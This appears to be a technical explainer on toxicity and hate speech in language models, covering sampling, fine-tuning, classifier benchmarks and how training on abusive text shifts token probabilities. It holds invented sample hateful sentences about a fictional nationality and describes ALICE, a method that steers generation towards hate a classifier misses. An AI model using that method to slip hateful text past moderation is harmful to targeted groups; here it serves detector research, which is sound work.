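# Toxicity and hate speech in language models: how fine-tuning on offensive text changes what they write

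## How a language model continues a text, and what fine-tuning is

Toxicity in language models is the tendency of text-generating systems to produce rude, abusive or hateful language. A language model is a neural network that takes in some text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. A program uses those probabilities to choose what comes next, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most such models learn from text scraped from the web, some of it offensive, so they can produce offensive language even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. This shifts the probabilities towards whatever that text contains, so fine-tuning on abusive tweets or the archive of a hateful forum can make offensive output more likely. Researchers can measure the change by examining the probabilities directly or by having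 the model generate many passages and scoring them.

### From scores to sentences

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), "This is preposterous!" might become six tokens, three of them pieces of "preposterous". The paper puts typical vocabularies at 30,000 to 250,000 tokens.

For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a score, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results:

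P(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which the softmax converts to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by about 2.7, and because the probabilities must sum to 1, the other tokens together lose as much probability as that token gains.

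The probability of a whole continuation follows from the chain rule, by which the probabilities of its tokens multiply, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In the textbook example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Likewise, the probability of a rare slur that takes three tokens is the product of three probabilities, one for each token given the text before it. Small changes compound when multiplied. If fine-tuning made each token of a twenty-token insult 10 per cent more probable, the whole insult would become nearly seven times as probable (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7).

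### Picking the next token

The simplest rule for choosing the next token, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one. It always continues a given prompt the same way, and the text tends to be dull. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell into loops under methods that search for the most probable continuation, because each repetition of a phrase made the next more likely. Drawing at random from the full distribution makes the text incoherent, because tens of thousands of tokens are each very unlikely but together come up often.

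Two settings help avoid both of these failures. Temperature divides every logit by a number τ before the softmax. At τ = 0.5, the four probabilities above become 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02; at τ = 10, they are almost equal. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9, it keeps the first three words, whose original probabilities add up to 0.92, and discards "that".

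This matters for toxicity because an offensive token is often an unlikely one. If the fourth word in the example were a swear word, plain sampling from the same model would produce it about 8% of the time and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 about 2%, while greedy decoding and nucleus sampling at 0.9 would never produce it. Studies use different settings. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 and stopped after 20 tokens. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) used a temperature of 0.7 with no nucleus cut-off and allowed 512 tokens. Their toxicity figures are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model.

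### Training, and training again

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. At each position in the training text, the model computes its probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the next word in the example were "all", the loss would be 0.82; if it were "that", the loss would be 2.53. An optimiser then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the correct token slightly more probable. The loss does not depend on what the text means, so the model is trained on a hateful sentence in the same way as on a recipe.

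The simplest form of fine-tuning continues pretraining on new text, with the same loss. When the new text all comes from one domain, this is called domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), a name from *Don't Stop Pretraining* by Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020). They further trained RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words and does not write continuations, on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or product reviews. Its loss on unseen text from the new domain fell in three of the four cases, for example from 1.32 to 0.99 on biomedical papers. It rose slightly on news, which RoBERTa's original training data already covered. They expected the most benefit where the new text was least like the old. Gehman and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, which does write continuations, and trained one copy on toxic web documents and another on non-toxic ones.

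Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a great deal of memory in a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is far smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at r = 4 hold about 98,000 in total. Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000, and the file that stores the fine-tuning result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Subtracting BA restores the original weights. A model fine-tuned on hate speech this way is therefore the original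 model plus a small file that is easy to share and remove.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets but falls behind once the data exceed what the added matrices can hold. A labelled hate-speech dataset of tens of thousands of short posts should be well within that limit, but a complete forum archive may exceed it. The experiments did not test either kind of data.

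### Perplexity and toxicity scores

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the probability that the model gives the text, corrected for length:

perplexity = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave four tokens equal probability at every step, and all others none, would have a perplexity of 4. For "all the" in the example, the value is about 1.7. After fine-tuning on abusive posts, perplexity on unseen posts of the same kind should drop, and a rise on ordinary text is a sign of damage. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the comparison is reliable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way, which a fine-tuned copy and its original normally do. Low perplexity on hateful text shows that a model predicts such text well, but finding out how often it would write such text after an ordinary prompt requires examining its output.

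Jain and colleagues define toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Wullach, Adler and Minkov, 2021) defines hate speech as expressing hateful or violent attitudes towards people because of a group they belong to, such as a race, nationality or religion, so plain swearing is not necessarily hate speech.

A toxicity classifier is a separate model that reads a text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. It is trained on comments that people labelled by hand. Gehman and Jain both used Google's Perspective API. Researchers commonly treat its score as the probability that a text is toxic, and count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher.

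### One offensive prompt, two kinds of model

A base model has only been pretrained. If it is given the first half of an abusive forum post, the most likely continuation, based on the web text it learned from, is the second half. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with suitable responses. Developers often add a stage in which people pick the better of two responses and the model is trained to make that response more likely. The term "instruction-tuned model" commonly covers both steps. In the input to such a model, the same half-post takes the place of a message that needs an answer, and the answers in the model's training data were mostly civil.

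Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, gave toxic and non-toxic prompts to both versions of two open models and scored the output with Perspective. They report the following "toxicity probabilities":

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.75% | 20.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 62.79% | 2.58% |
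| Mistral 7B, base | 99.50% | 21.67% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 79.26% | 4.67% |

They describe the percentage as an average toxicity score, but it cannot be one, because 98.75 per cent is above the maximum score they give for the same model, 0.84. It seems more likely to be a share of prompts or of outputs. They also do not say how many continuations they sampled per prompt. The gap between the versions is wide enough to hold despite these problems, but the exact figures are not very reliable. In a much larger comparison, Jain and colleagues tested 62 models and also found lower toxicity after instruction tuning and after preference training, whichever preference training method the developers had used. Average scores ranged from 0.078 for a chat version of Llama 2 to 0.328 for Pythia, a base model.

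*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compares base and fine-tuned models token by token. At most positions, both rank the same token first. They differ mainly near the start of a response and in matters of style, such as transitions and safety disclaimers. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a related experiment in which a large base model writes the text and a small instruction-tuned model supplies a single word wherever the large model gives no word a clearly higher probability than the rest. Its hypothesis is that the base model already contains the narrow, assistant-like distributions, and that a few stylistic words are enough to lead it into them.

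Neither work is about offensive prompts in particular, but the chain rule suggests how a refusal prevents abuse. Once the first few tokens form an apology, every later token is conditional on that apology, which makes abuse unlikely. On this reading, the model can still produce the abusive continuations, and a fairly small change at the start of the response keeps them from appearing.

### Who trains models on offensive text

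Much of this training is done to help detect hate speech. Detectors need labelled examples, which are scarce. The five datasets that Wullach and colleagues used had only 1,000 to 6,000 hateful posts each. For every dataset they fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, one on the hateful posts and one on the rest, and had each write short posts from an empty prompt. They then used a classifier to score the hateful copy's posts and discarded those below 0.7, which were about two thirds of the total. With 240,000 synthetic posts added to their training data, three kinds of detector improved by an average of 3 to 13 per cent on F1, a score that combines how many of the hateful posts a detector catches with how many of the posts it flags are actually hateful. Most of the improvement came from catching more of the hateful posts.

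This reason for fine-tuning a generator has since weakened. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtained 791,000 labelled samples about 34 identity groups by prompting eight ready-made models, without fine-tuning any of them on hateful text. Some detectors, such as HateBERT, do get further pretraining on abusive text, but they classify text rather than write it.

Other people want a model that writes offensive text. Social scientists can fine-tune a model on one community's posts and then prompt it to find out what that community tends to say about a politician or a minority, for example. Others want to provoke people, as with GPT-4chan, a 2022 model trained on posts from 4chan's politics board. Such models can also be used for abuse. Jurafsky and Martin cite research from 2020 in which language models imitated the writing of online extremists, and such text could help extremist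 movements recruit. They also describe Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took offline 16 hours after its launch in 2016, when it had begun to post racial slurs. Tay had learned this language partly from users who seemed to be teaching it on purpose.

Developers often train models on toxic text without intending to. GPT-2's pretraining text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues found a significant amount of toxic text in that corpus and in an open copy of it, along with many news articles that had circulated in forums Reddit later banned. Anyone who fine-tunes on unfiltered forum data runs the same risk on a smaller scale. Filtering helps only partly. Jain and colleagues still found toxic passages in mC4, a web corpus whose makers had removed every page containing a word from a list of bad words. Jurafsky and Martin point out that toxicity classifiers, when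 used as filters, wrongly flag harmless text by speakers of African American English, and that models trained on the remaining text are worse at recognising toxicity.

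## Swearing and attacks on groups are different quantities

Fine-tuning on offensive text can make a model swear more, attack people more often for belonging to a group, or both. These are separate changes, because a sentence can contain either one without the other. The four examples below use an invented nationality.

| | No attack on a group | Attack on a group |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing | "I dropped my damn keys down the bloody drain again." | "The damn Ruritanians ruin every bloody town they move to." |
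| No swearing | "The Ruritanian bakery opens at eight." | "Ruritanians are charming, but it would be unwise to give one a position of trust." |

The sentence about the keys harms nobody. The one about positions of trust contains no word that a filter could catch, yet it could lose a Ruritanian a job. Researchers call an attack on a group that contains no slur or swear word implicit hate. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research finding that implicit hate can do as much damage as the explicit kind. The table includes the bakery sentence because it names the group without attacking it, and classifiers often get such sentences wrong.

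### Insults, slurs and quotations

Some sentences are harder to classify. "You bloody idiot, you've blocked my drive" insults one person. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) would not count it as hate speech, because it does not target a protected group or a person for belonging to one. If the speaker adds "just like a Ruritanian", it becomes an attack on a group, although it still addresses only the driver. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a benchmark of moderation models, includes separate questions about which group a post targets or mentions and whether the abuse is aimed at the group in general or at an individual as a member of it.

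The answer also depends on which groups count. Röttger and colleagues use a list close to that of anti-discrimination law, with characteristics such as race, religion, disability, sex and sexual orientation, so they don't class a death wish against all capitalists as hate speech. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also counts attacks on political groups, which made up 66% of the hateful tweets in its German sample. Removing politics from the list would cut the German hate rate to about a third of its current level.

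Members of a group often use a slur for that group among themselves, in a friendly or defiant way, so even a slur is not always an attack. Whether a use is reclaimed like this depends on who is speaking, which is hard to judge in generated text because the only speaker is the one the prompt implies. Reclaimed slurs are also hard to test across languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the HateCheck tests to ten languages, leaves them out because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

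Quoted attacks cause a similar problem. "Calling Ruritanians untrustworthy is a disgrace" repeats an attack in order to oppose it, which researchers call counterspeech. A news report may repeat the same attack without comment. Neither text attacks the group, though both contain the wording of an attack. Sample length also matters, because a continuation as short as the 20 tokens in *RealToxicityPrompts* can end after the quotation but before the condemnation.

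### Labelling offensive tweets and hateful tweets

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) set out to separate hate speech from offensive language because earlier studies had tended to merge them. They took a public list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech, found Twitter users who had posted them, and randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets containing a listed term. At least three paid workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers instructed them that a word alone, however offensive, did not make a tweet hateful.

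A word list designed to find hate speech mostly found tweets with swearing and rough talk. Of the 24,802 tweets that received a majority label, only 5% were hate speech, while 76% were offensive but not hateful.

Davidson and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels. Its overall F1 score was 0.90, but that figure mostly reflects the large offensive class. The classifier found 61% of the hateful tweets (its recall), and 44% of the tweets it marked as hateful really were (its precision). The precision is low largely because there were far more offensive tweets than hateful ones. The classifier wrongly marked only about 5% of the offensive tweets as hateful, but 5% of nearly 19,000 is more than 900, and it correctly identified about 750 hateful tweets. The researchers trained the final version on the same tweets it then labeled, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

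The classifier was most confident about tweets with several racist or homophobic slurs, and the hateful tweets it labeled harmless tended to contain no slurs or curse words. The human labels were also biased, because workers generally treated racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist terms as only offensive. This bias may have carried over into later models. When Röttger and colleagues trained a classifier on the same tweets, it correctly classified 35% of their template sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the six other groups they tested.

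Davidson and colleagues searched by keyword, so their percentages describe only tweets that contain a listed term. Tonneau and colleagues instead drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three trained annotators read each tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful. Offensive tweets were more common than hateful ones in every language, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese.

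That ratio makes hate hard to measure, even with a classifier built to find it. For each language and country, Tonneau and colleagues examined the 50 tweets that the best available model scored highest for hate. On average, 32.3% of them were offensive but not hateful. In five of the twelve samples, including English and the United States, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones among these top-scoring tweets. Many of the harmless tweets that ranked high quoted or mentioned someone else's hate speech.

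### Testing harmless swearing and polite hatred

HateCheck is a set of 3,728 short sentences, each written to have a clear correct label and divided among 29 tests. Röttger and colleagues based the tests on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests contain different forms of hate, and eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble it. Most of the sentences come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups. Five annotators checked every sentence, and the team dropped those on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

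The team ran the tests on four classifiers, and the table gives results for two. One is the December 2020 version of Perspective, using its "identity attack" score rather than its general toxicity score. The other is BERT, a language model that reads text but does not write it, fine-tuned on Davidson's tweets.

| Test | Correct label | Perspective, identity attack | BERT trained on Davidson's tweets |
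|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swearing | not hateful | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Hate with swearing | hateful | 100.0% | 82.9% |
| Implicit attack on a group | hateful | 85.0% | 71.4% |
| Hate with a slur | hateful | 66.0% | 60.4% |
| Reclaimed slur | not hateful | 28.4% | 39.5% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | not hateful | 15.6% | 26.6% |
| Counterspeech that refers to hate | not hateful | 18.4% | 29.1% |
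| Abuse of an individual | not hateful | 84.6% | 27.7% |
| Neutral sentence naming a group | not hateful | 84.1% | 20.6% |

Both classifiers could tell plain swearing from hate, so a classifier can learn this distinction if its training labels separate the two. They did badly on most of the other hard cases. Perspective's identity score misclassified more than four in five sentences that condemned hate, and BERT usually mistook an insult to one person for an attack on a group.

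HateCheck sentences are much cleaner than real posts, so a classifier that scores well on them may still do poorly on real posts. Tonneau and colleagues compared results on HateCheck and random tweets using average precision, a measure of how consistently a classifier ranks hateful texts above the rest. In English, Perspective's identity score reached 95.1% on HateCheck and 10.1% on the tweets. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports similarly poor results on the same tweets. The best ready-made model reached 0.31 on the French sample and 0.07 on the American one, where 1 would be perfect.

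Implicit hate needed its own dataset because keyword searches rarely find it. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to write one. They gathered example sentences about 13 minority groups, taking harmless ones from blogs and news articles and implicitly hateful ones from hate forums and Reddit. They gave GPT-3 several examples of one kind about one group, and it wrote similar ones. The researchers read the output, added the best sentences to the examples and repeated the process. The finished dataset has 274,186 statements, about half of them from hateful prompts, and 98.2% of the statements contain no word from a list of profanities.

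For about 14,000 of the statements they used a method called ALICE, which makes sentences that a classifier is likely to get wrong. At each step it ranks the candidate tokens w by a sum of two terms:

score(w) = 0.5 log P(w | text so far) + 0.5 log P(wrong label | text so far, w)

The first probability comes from GPT-3 and keeps the sentence fluent, while the second comes from a toxicity classifier. After a hateful prompt the wrong label is "benign", so the search favours attacks that the classifier would label harmless, and after a benign prompt it favours harmless sentences that the classifier would flag as toxic.

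ToxiGen labels each statement according to its prompt, and these labels are only roughly right. In a comparison of 250 statements, when GPT-3 wrote without ALICE, human raters found 95.2% of the statements from benign prompts harmless, but only 67.7% of those from hateful prompts toxic. With ALICE, the second figure fell to 40.3%, because ALICE steered the text towards a benign score and often made it benign. Each statement in a separate set of 792 was labelled by three human raters, and 94.6% of those they found toxic were also hate speech.

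HateBERT, the abuse classifier, had an AUC of 0.57 on that human-rated set before training on ToxiGen and 0.96 after. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic statement scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The gains were smaller on three sets of hateful text written by people. On a collection of implicit hate from Twitter, for example, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.67. Part of the larger gain on the human-rated set probably came from learning GPT-3's style.

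Hartvigsen and colleagues also measured how much of each existing dataset contained no listed profanities. The share was 30.2% for Davidson's tweets and 92.2% for a dataset from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Annotators had labelled only 11.3% of the Stormfront sentences as hate, so most of the sentences without profanity were not attacks. Still, fine-tuning on Davidson's tweets would often expose a model to swear words and slurs, while fine-tuning on the Stormfront sentences would expose it to few, however hostile the forum's users were to other groups.

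### Swear words and group names in GPT-2's text

In an appendix, Gehman and colleagues extend the distinction from people's tweets to a language model. They counted swear words in their prompts using a public list, and mentions of groups using six words: "woman", "gay" and "black" for minorities, and "man", "straight" and "white" for majorities. They then measured how closely these counts followed Perspective's toxicity score for the prompt.

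Toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.43 with swear words, 0.10 with minority mentions and 0.04 with majority mentions. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two quantities have in common, so swearing accounts for about 18% of the variation in toxicity scores and minority mentions for about 1%.

This does not show that swearing makes up more of the real toxicity in these prompts than hostility to groups does. The toxicity scores come from a classifier, Perspective, and such classifiers rely heavily on swear words, as Gehman and colleagues acknowledge. The correlation would be high even if Perspective simply reacted to the words on the list. The figure for minorities measures mentions, most of which are not attacks. It is also based on only three words, which leave out most minorities, and one of them, "black", is often a colour. The researchers chose their sentences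 to cover the toxicity scale evenly, so the correlations would differ in ordinary web text.

Swearing and mentions of groups both tended to carry over from the prompt into what GPT-2 wrote. The correlation between prompt and continuation was 0.169 for swearing, 0.13 for minority words and 0.08 for majority words. Gehman and colleagues suggest that copying from the prompt may be one way toxicity spreads. The effects are statistically clear but small. The result for group words doesn't measure how often GPT-2 attacked anyone, and it also has an innocent explanation, since a text that begins with a woman will usually go on to mention her.

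Newer models also carry over the tone of a prompt. Zhang and colleagues read a selection of highly toxic outputs from seven models and found that the type of toxicity in the prompt, such as insult or profanity, often reappeared in the response. They selected the outputs arbitrarily, so their finding supports the pattern but doesn't measure how common it is.

The same appendix gives Perspective's scores for whole documents in two web corpora. One is GPT-2's own training text and the other is OpenWebText, the open copy of it. These are the shares that scored 0.5 or more:

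| Perspective score | OpenWebText | GPT-2's training text |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Profanity | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Identity attack | 5.5% | 5.0% |

The scores suggest that attacks on groups are more than twice as common in OpenWebText as swearing, but there are good reasons not to take them literally. Toxicity is supposed to be the broad category, yet more documents pass the threshold for identity attack than for toxicity, so 0.5 cannot mean the same thing on both scales. In the random tweets, in contrast, offensive posts are always more common than hateful ones, although tweets and web articles are different kinds of text.

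*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective's developers normalised its scores on data that was half toxic and half not. If a score of 0.5 means even odds in such data, it is no evidence either way. In a corpus where 1% of documents attack a group, a document that scored 0.5 would have only a 1% chance of being an attack, and one that scored 0.9 would have about an 8% chance. News articles about racism or religion could easily produce many such scores. The 5.5% is useful for choosing documents to read, but it is a poor estimate of how much hate the corpus contains.

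### How one score misleads in both directions

General toxicity scores rise sharply with swearing but only slightly with polite hatred. The data-labelling company Surge AI collected 500 harmless social media posts that contained swearing and 500 toxic ones. Perspective gave a toxicity score above 0.9 to 61% of the harmless posts and 87% of the toxic ones. Surge AI chose the posts itself, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but they are too high to be explained by a few odd examples.

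*Lost in Moderation*, a 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues of five commercial moderation services on four datasets, is the better source on politely worded hatred. On ToxiGen, counting only statements that all human reviewers had labelled the same way, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service missed 33.2% of the hateful statements. On HateXplain, a dataset of short and openly abusive posts, Perspective made the opposite error, flagging 42.3% of the posts that were not hateful. The words that contributed most to those false alarms included a swear word, the insults "loser" and "coward", and the word "gay".

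Perspective usually scored hateful ToxiGen statements higher than harmless ones (AUC 0.83), but most hateful statements still scored below the 0.5 threshold. A study that counts only scores above 0.5 ignores the differences among scores below it.

The consequences for fine-tuning experiments follow from simple arithmetic. Many studies report the toxic fraction, the share of sampled continuations that score above a threshold. If the four combinations of swearing and attack make up shares s, h, b and n of a model's output, then

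toxic fraction = p₁s + p₂h + p₃b + p₄n

where s is swearing alone, h is polite attacks, b is both together, n is neither, and each p is the proportion of that kind that the classifier flags. The figures above suggest rough values of 0.61 for swearing alone, 0.25 for polite attacks, 0.87 for both and 0.01 for neither. They come from different datasets and thresholds, so the results below are an illustration and not an estimate for any real model.

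| Invented model | Swearing alone | Polite attacks | Both | Neither | Toxic fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5% | 2% | 1% | 92% | 5.3% |
| After training on crude but friendly chat | 25% | 2% | 1% | 72% | 17.3% |
| After training on a polite hate forum | 0% | 12% | 1% | 87% | 4.7% |

Training on the crude chat more than triples the toxic fraction, but the model attacks groups exactly as often as before. Training on the polite forum raises attacks on groups from 3% of continuations to 13%, but the toxic fraction falls slightly because the model stops swearing. A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that the chat made the model hateful and that the forum did no harm.

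Real models may well resemble the chat example. Zhang and colleagues charted Perspective's separate scores for their seven models. Among outputs with a toxicity score of 0.8 or more, scores for profanity and insult were high, while scores for identity attack were comparatively low. High toxicity in these models seems to consist largely of swearing and insults. Part of the pattern could come from the classifier, since the charts would leave out any polite attacks that Perspective missed.

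### Reporting two rates

An experiment on offensive fine-tuning needs at least two results, a swearing rate and a group-attack rate, each measured on the same prompts before and after training. Counting the outputs that contain only swearing, only a group attack, both, or neither also shows whether new attacks come with swearing.

The swearing rate is easy to measure because a program can search the continuations for words on a list. Public lists often mix swear words with slurs, as did the one Gehman and colleagues used to block words in GPT-2's output. It is better to count slurs separately, because otherwise a rise in racist abuse can be mistaken for a rise in swearing.

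The group-attack rate takes more work. It requires a written definition, a list of the groups that count, and a decision about quotation and reclaimed slurs. If a classifier does the counting, its errors have to come out of the result. Suppose that it flags a share h of real attacks and a share f of everything else. The true rate is then

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (h − f)

With Perspective's ToxiGen figures (h = 24.6%, f = 1.2%), a flagged rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 16%. With its HateXplain figures (h = 79.4%, f = 42.3%), the same 5% gives an impossible negative rate. Error rates measured on one kind of text evidently do not carry over to another. The correction is sound only if h and f come from a random, human-labeled sample of the model's own continuations.

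Some recent evaluations separate swearing from attacks on groups. *aiXamine* (2025), a test suite for language models, has a model continue toxic prompts and scores the results separately for profanity, insult, identity attack and other categories. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), which tests six models in Singapore's less widely supported languages, reports a "hateful response rate" that counts toxic language only if it targets a protected group. This separation is becoming routine in moderation research. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* instructs models to classify general profanity as non-hate, and *To Jev or Not?* does the same with offensive language that attacks no group.

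Other studies still combine swearing and attacks on groups. *CausalDetox* (2026), a study of ways to make models less toxic, asked human raters for a single toxicity rating that covers slurs, threats, harassment and demeaning language about groups. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) uses Detoxify, an open classifier with separate scores for obscenity, insult and identity attack, but counts a post as offensive if any score exceeds 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and describe a recurring pattern in which researchers use the general toxicity score to answer a question about hate speech without mentioning the mismatch.

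A classifier's bias can also differ from one score to another. *How AI Fails* (2025) ran an open classifier on 10,000 texts in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average "obscene" score was 2.4 times as high for the African American English texts, and the average "identity hate" score was nearly nine times as high. The texts may have differed in content as well as dialect, but with a gap that large, fine-tuning on African American English could raise a model's "identity hate" score even if the model attacked groups no more often than before. Reading a sample of the flagged continuations would show whether they attack anyone.

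## How training on offensive text moves next-token probabilities

Fine-tuning on offensive text adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss on that text. The effect on the probability of a swear word or slur is easiest to see if we first ignore the weights and treat the logits as numbers that training can change directly.

### The gradient on each logit

Let uᵢ be the logit of token i, and let y be the token that came next in the corpus. Putting the softmax into the loss gives

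loss = −log P(y) = −u_y + log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Raising u_y lowers the first term by the same amount. Raising any logit uᵢ, including u_y, increases the second term at the rate exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ), which is P(i). The gradient is therefore P(y) − 1 for the token that came next and P(i) for every other token. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so it raises the observed token's logit and lowers all the others. The increase is larger the less probable the observed token was, and each decrease is proportional to that token's probability.

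The same context can occur many times in a corpus with different next tokens. If token i follows in a fraction qᵢ of the cases, averaging over them gives

gradient on uᵢ = P(i) − qᵢ

Training raises a token's logit if the token appears in the corpus more often than the model predicts, lowers it if the token appears less often, and stops changing it when the predicted and actual frequencies match.

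### A toy example with a swear word and a slur

Suppose only three tokens can follow some context: a neutral word, a swear word and a slur. The numbers in this example are invented. Each step has size 1 and acts directly on the logits.

| | Neutral word | Swear word | Slur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.970 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Frequency in the corpus | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| Gradient (model minus corpus) | 0.27 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
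| Change in logit at the first step | −0.27 | +0.23 | +0.04 |
| Model after 1 step | 0.954 | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| Model after 5 steps | 0.830 | 0.139 | 0.031 |
| Model after 10 steps | 0.721 | 0.237 | 0.042 |

We calculate the row for one step by multiplying each starting probability by e to the power of its logit change, which gives 0.740, 0.0252 and 0.0104. We then divide each result by their sum, 0.776, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

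The first step makes the swear word 62% more probable and the slur 34% more probable. The swear word gains more because its frequency in the corpus is much higher than its initial probability in the model. If the two frequencies were swapped, with slurs at 0.25 and swear words at 0.05, the slur would gain 64% and the swear word 33%. Offensive words make up 30% of both corpora, but the model would mostly learn swearing from the first and slurs from the second. After ten steps on the first corpus, the swear word's probability has moved 94% of the way to its corpus frequency and the rarer slur's has moved 79%, so a short training run would exaggerate the difference between them.

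Fine-tuning can also make a slur more likely when the corpus contains none. Suppose the corpus frequencies are 0.75 for the neutral word, 0.25 for the swear word and zero for the slur. The slur's probability still rises from 0.010 to 0.012 after one step, because the neutral word's logit falls much further than the slur's. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning losses, proves more generally that when logits can move freely, a training step on one token shrinks the gap between any two others, so the less likely one gains probability relative to the more likely one. In the toy example the rise is temporary, since further training drives the slur's probability towards its corpus frequency of zero. A brief run on crude but harmless chat could still leave slurs slightly more likely than before.

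### How small shifts add up over a continuation

A percentage point or two per token sounds like very little, but a continuation has many positions. If each token has a probability r of being offensive, independently of the others, then

share of n-token continuations with an offensive token = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

*RealToxicityPrompts* uses 20-token continuations. At that length, if each token has a 1% chance of being offensive, 18% of continuations contain at least one offensive token. At 3%, where the toy model starts, 46% do. The model's first training step raises the per-token rate to 4.6% and the share of affected continuations to 61%. Length matters just as much as the per-token rate. At 100 tokens, even a 1% rate affects 63% of continuations.

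The independence assumption is false, however. Offensive words cluster in the text that models learn from, and once a model has produced one, that word becomes part of the context for everything after it. Prompts influence the next token in the same way, so tests with toxic prompts provide evidence of this effect. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google model of that name, reports that the toxicity of continuations closely followed that of the prompt in a test with 10,000 prompts and 25 continuations of each. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) reports that models in experiments amplified the toxicity they were given.

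When offensive tokens cluster, fewer continuations contain any at the same average rate, but those that do contain more. If the average stays at 3% per token but the probability jumps to 30% straight after an offensive token, the probability after a clean token must be about 2.2%. The share of 20-token continuations with any offensive token then drops from 46% to 36%. Because the total number of offensive tokens is unchanged, the affected continuations have 1.7 each on average, compared with 1.3 under independence. The simple formula becomes exact again if r means the probability of an offensive token given that all earlier tokens were clean.

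Fine-tuning a language model on abusive posts can make it more likely to produce an offensive token. It can also make a second offensive token more likely once the first has appeared, because the posts contain examples of what tends to follow such a token.

### Topics, targets, stance and format

Most of the tokens in an abusive post are ordinary words, and training on the post changes their probabilities too. If posts on a forum often follow the word "Ruritanians" with accusations, training on them makes accusing verbs and adjectives more probable in that context, although none of these words is offensive alone. A model can learn implicit hate this way without any change in its use of swear words or slurs.

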